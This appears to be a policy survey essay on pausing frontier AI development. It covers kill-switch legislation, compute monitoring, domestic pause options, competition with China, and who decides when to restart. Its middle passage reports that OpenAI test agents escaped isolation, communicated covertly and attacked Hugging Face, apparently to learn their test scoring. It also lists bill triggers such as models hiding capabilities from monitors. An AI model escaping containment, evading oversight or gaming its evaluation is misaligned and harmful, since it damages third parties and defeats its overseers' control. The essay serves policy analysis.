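California's legislature passed a bill that covered development, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a training run, the model and every version of it under their control. Developers would have decided the conditions for a shutdown themselves, but they would have had to set them out in advance and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

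The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require companies to submit their most advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar them from deploying those systems without taking part. The ban covers only deployment, so a company could still train a model and use it internally.

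An accident in July 2026 drew more attention to another bill. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and reached the open internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test would score them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and Perez recounts that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

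OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after determining that one of four things had happened:

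- something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- the model hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- the model escaped control, for example by pursuing a goal that nobody had given it or by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

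None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The penalty for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. Thirty days of disobedience could therefore cost up to $600 million, the same as the maximum EU fine for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion.

The bill is a poor fit for both the July break-in at Hugging Face and the "awkward" use of export law in June, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as an answer to both. The break-in began in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill's exclusion for such tests applied, although the agents had left the test environment by the time they did any harm. In June there was only evidence that users could get round a safeguard, which is not one of the four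 kinds of incident in the bill.

The definition of a covered company creates another gap. The company must offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "it" means one model, the law would not cover any new model, including the unreleased one involved in the July attack. Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days and could fix the problem then. The published text dates from 13 July, before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain some of the poor fit.

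The larger difference from the *Science* proposal is that the emergency power begins after an incident, so a test showing that a model could help make a pathogen would not trigger it. The bill also doesn't mention training. An order to stop a model from producing output would interrupt reinforcement learning, because the model learns by attempting tasks, but the company could continue other kinds of training.

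Congress had passed neither bill when Perez completed his survey in October. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. President Trump could still veto the bills.

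### The danger of abuse

A government that can stop a dangerous model can also stop a company it dislikes. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called the system that emerged in June a licensing system in disguise and argued that the industry could not reasonably have expected export controls. In October, Londono (2026) warned in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, also for Cato, that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether safety concerns or hostility to Anthropic motivated the directive.

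The suspicion had some basis. Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in a dispute because the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Neither ruling concerned the June directive, but the August one shows that the fear of retaliation is reasonable.

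Anthropic objected to the June directive but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress also supports a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the president.

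The government stopped Fable without a dedicated law, so refusing to pass one would not remove the power. Officials would have to improvise with laws written for other purposes, and they would not have to publish their reasons. A statute could make regular use of the power more likely, but it would also give courts a definite standard for judging the government's reasons.

Court review may still come too late. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider and 60 days to go to an appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The June episode lasted 19 days, and a court could easily take longer to rule. The bill sets no expiry date for orders. If they expired unless the government renewed them with published reasons, a mistaken or malicious order would do less harm.

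## Carrying out a pause: enforcement, rivals and restarting

A government with the legal power to order a pause still has to decide which activities to stop. Training builds a new model. Post-training improves an existing model, usually at much lower cost, for example by giving it practice at using software. Inference means running a finished model, for customers or for the company's own staff. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat the power to restrict each as a separate capacity, because a government may need one without the others.

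A ban on new training is not enough once a dangerous model exists, because the model's owner can still run thousands of copies, improve them through post-training, or use them to design the next model. A conditional pause will nearly always face this problem, because the finding that triggers it comes from testing an already trained model. The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was running its models in a test, so a ban on training would not have interrupted it. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order had the opposite gap, since it cut off users but did not restrict training.

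### Watching chips and data centres

Frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few dozen advanced factories, so most enforcement plans start with the hardware. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave 35 possible measures preliminary ratings for technical readiness.

| Task | No technical obstacle | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the chips | Shipment records, inspections of data centres | Chips that report their own location |
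| Controlling their use | Kill switches and other controls at the data centre | Limits built into chips, monitoring software |
| Containing the models | Limits on access and on open release | Models that run only on particular hardware |

The methods that are ready mostly suit blunt measures, such as counting chips or switching off a data centre. It is harder to prove that nobody is using an operating data centre for a forbidden training run, especially if the owner wants to hide one.

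*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block any training run above a set amount of computation. The paper compares it to income tax, where the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money before workers receive it, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. The equivalent of withholding would be a chip that stops working at the limit or needs a licence to run.

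Audits alone would be too slow. Some proposals call for extra scrutiny of training runs above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and of data centres capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. If the first figure were a ceiling, a data centre of that size, running at full speed, would reach it in a little over a day:

10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

Real training runs use only part of a data centre's capacity, but at a third of full speed, training would still take only three and a half days. An inspector who visited monthly would probably arrive after the company had finished the model.

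A fixed ceiling also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If they become 2.5 times more efficient each year, the rate Bengio and colleagues reported, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need 4 × 10²⁴ in a year and 6.4 × 10²³ in three years. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts lower the ceiling whenever a new model matches an older one's test results with less computation. This would keep the rule up to date, but each cut would extend it to smaller data centres and more people who are doing nothing dangerous.

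Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that better algorithms make any chips that escape the controls more powerful. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, considers algorithmic research much harder to monitor than chips. Barnett and colleagues list ways to restrict the research itself, including banning certain lines of work and tracking where key researchers are. They see no technical obstacle to tracking people, but the political and legal obstacles in a democracy would be large.

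Monitoring the large data centres also does little to control a model that has already left the company. A thief can run a stolen copy on unmonitored chips. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, and a government cannot recall those copies. Most plans for a halt therefore depend on strong security and limits on open release, and a government would need both in place before the pause began.

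### A simpler order at home

Pausing companies in one country is easier than policing a treaty, because the government can send in auditors and punish anyone who deceives them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project in August, sets out four options and argues that the United States could already pause its own companies with little preparation.

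The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers, which would leave none for training but let customers keep their service. This would suit a case in which the danger lies in the next model. It is the wrong remedy if the current model can already help people break into computer systems, because companies would then run more of that model for the public.

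As a second option, the government could let some research resume under quotas. Lifland and colleagues suggest that at least 70 per cent of computing power should go to outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research, which leaves no more than 5 per cent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research. They would then have little reason to disguise valuable capability research as safety research, and auditors would not have to judge whether each project was about safety.

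The third option, an alternative to the quotas, would restrict which models companies may use to automate AI research. Companies might have to wait nine months after training a model before using it to help build its successors.

The last option sets a limit on risk, such as 1 per cent existential risk per month, with outside assessors estimating how much each company creates. A company exactly at that limit for a year would create a total risk of about 11 per cent (1 − 0.99¹²), so the example is less cautious than it looks. Lifland and colleagues think this system would be the best if regulators ran it well, but warn that such subjective estimates leave more room for government malice or incompetence.

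### How often people stop harmful systems

The record of stopping harmful AI systems is poor so far. Perez had two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, independently classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. He settled their disagreements by a procedure set in advance. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 incidents. In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was causing the harm.

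In the other 241 cases, institutions did most of the stopping. Companies withdrew products, agencies and courts issued orders, and platforms cut off services. Automatic technical cut-offs accounted for only 32.

Perez also examined why nobody had stopped the 972 systems. In 340 cases, somebody had the means to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For autonomous systems, technology was usually what was missing, in 30 of 35 cases.

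Officials with a new legal power could therefore still be unable to stop an autonomous system. The evidence for this is limited, because it covers only 35 cases and only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents. Most of the others involved vehicles and robots. The finding about legal authority also depends heavily on Perez's decision to count deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, even though nobody can reliably screen such content in advance.

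The database covers deployed systems and mostly records harms from content, such as defamation and misinformation. It contains no evidence about halting a training run, and it is less likely to include a stop that prevented harm. The 80 per cent figure therefore describes reported harms and cannot predict how often a pause order would fail.

### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

If one country pauses, its rivals can use the time to catch up, and the American lead is short. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Both estimates exclude unreleased models, so the real lead may be longer.

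If the cybersecurity gap holds, a model with hacking abilities like those OpenAI confirmed in Astra on 1 September would be free to download around March or April 2027. An American pause could not prevent that, but it would give defenders some time to fix the flaws such a model can find.

Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies learn from American models through distillation (training a model on another model's answers), and they could also steal algorithms or weights. They would have less to copy if American companies stopped improving their models.

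How much this helps depends on how far Chinese developers rely on copying. A three-month American lead would last three months if Chinese developers kept up their usual speed during the pause, six months at half speed and a year at a quarter. Lifland and colleagues do not estimate how much Chinese developers would slow down, and their speed would probably change during the pause. They could go on copying existing American models until they caught up, but after that they would have to make their own advances. The argument therefore gives more reason to think that China would struggle to pull ahead than that America would keep its lead.

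Under the first option from Lifland and colleagues, American models would stay on sale, so competitors could keep learning from the models' answers. Halting deployment would stop that but would also cut off customers, and neither kind of pause prevents theft.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei, by contrast, argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz, a commentator who thinks Anthropic's own precautions are badly inadequate, agrees. A three-month lead leaves room for a short pause, but a long pause would need Chinese cooperation or much stronger controls on chips.

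### When restraint helps and when it backfires

Carlsmith thinks restraint helps when developers need more time to make the next generation of models safe. AI systems may eventually do most of the safety research, but they will need time too. He is most confident about the case for "building the brakes", or creating the option to slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears. He complains that people who accept that restraint might be necessary for survival but still oppose it are in effect planning to die if it is.

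He also lists several ways restraint could do harm. An international scheme could concentrate power by pushing AI development into a few closely controlled projects. A badly designed one could give an advantage to authoritarian governments. A clumsy pause could provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer, and progress that built up during it could reach society all at once when it ended.

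Avoiding a concentration of power and restraining foreign competitors call for different designs. A short domestic pause concentrates little power but does nothing to stop foreign competitors. A global halt would cover them too, but enforcing it requires a much more powerful authority. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international restraint, though less so about domestic regulation.

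### Companies offer to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked for tools to pace AI development. Perez notes that they included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's Shane Legg.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. He did so because AI was speeding up its own development and because he feared that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, setting common limits on progress for companies in democracies, and trying to coordinate with China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day.

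This proposal was to slow down rather than pause. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

Critics objected to letting companies set the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. An agreed slowdown tends to keep companies in their current positions, which benefits the leader.

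A pause agreed between companies may also be illegal. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver. In November most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A government pause order largely avoids the problem, because a company can obey it without agreeing on anything with its competitors.

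President Trump did not adopt the idea of slowing down. On 29 September he and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends that each company have internal controls, a dedicated internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and Perez found no provision in it for stopping an AI system.

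Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), published on 30 November. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Six weeks is about half of the three-month lead over the best open-weight model.

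Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Without a law, it can shorten this wait at any time. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland and colleagues suggest nine months.

### China's response

The Chinese government has not agreed to slow down. Two days after Amodei's September essay, a foreign ministry spokesperson warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The essay gave China a reason for suspicion. Amodei had also called for continued limits on advanced chip sales to China and warned against a Chinese lead, according to The News International's *China hits back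 at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

"Development is paramount," Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Gao, who sits on a Chinese national committee that advises on AI strategy, wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy without holding back the technology.

On 8 December a journalist asked China's foreign ministry whether the country would agree to a coordinated slowdown. The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not say yes or no, but said China supported talks on AI safety at the United Nations and timely measures to prevent a loss of control (张, 2026, *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？*). Her answer leaves room for negotiation. China and the United States have also begun to cooperate on a smaller scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the White House's steps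 towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

A treaty could start with an easier kind of inspection. Barnett and colleagues think rival states could easily check whether chip factories had shut down, using satellite images and measurements of electricity use. But closing factories only limits the supply of new chips and would not stop anyone from running dangerous models on the chips they already have.

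### Who decides when to restart

Perez found that none of the forty instruments he surveyed fully specifies when a stopped system may run again. Under the *Science* proposal, someone would have to judge when protections are adequate.

The company has the most to gain from restarting, and a regulator may lack the expertise to judge alone whether restarting is safe. Outside evaluators such as the nonprofit METR, whose staff already have employee-like access at Anthropic, could examine the evidence on site and publish their findings. The regulator could then decide, subject to court review.

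International approval is harder. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops further progress, from "green-lighting", which lets developers take the next step once it is safe enough. He doubts that countries could easily judge the safety of one another's models without sharing algorithms and other secrets. Two rivals might therefore agree on a halt but have no acceptable way to end it.

A pause also has to allow the research that would let it end. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. An order that banned all use of a dangerous model would prevent that study. The safety quota that Lifland and colleagues propose would allow it, but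 rivals could also read the published results.

Adequate protections may never be developed. An order with no end date would then become a permanent ban that no legislature had voted for, while one with a fixed end date would let the developer release the model just because time had run out. Orders that lapse unless the government renews them would avoid both outcomes and limit abuse, because officials would have to explain at each renewal why the developer's evidence fell short.

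Ending a pause could cause a sudden jump in capability. If a pause stopped large training runs for two years while chips and algorithms kept improving at the rates Bengio and colleagues reported (together about 3.5 times a year), the same budget would buy about 12 times as much effective training at the end. If only chips improved (about 1.4 times a year), it would buy about twice as much.

Regulators could make the jump less abrupt by raising the limit in steps. If they doubled the permitted amount of effective training every three months and tested the resulting models each time, a twelvefold increase would take about a year. This would give competitors who had never paused another year to advance.
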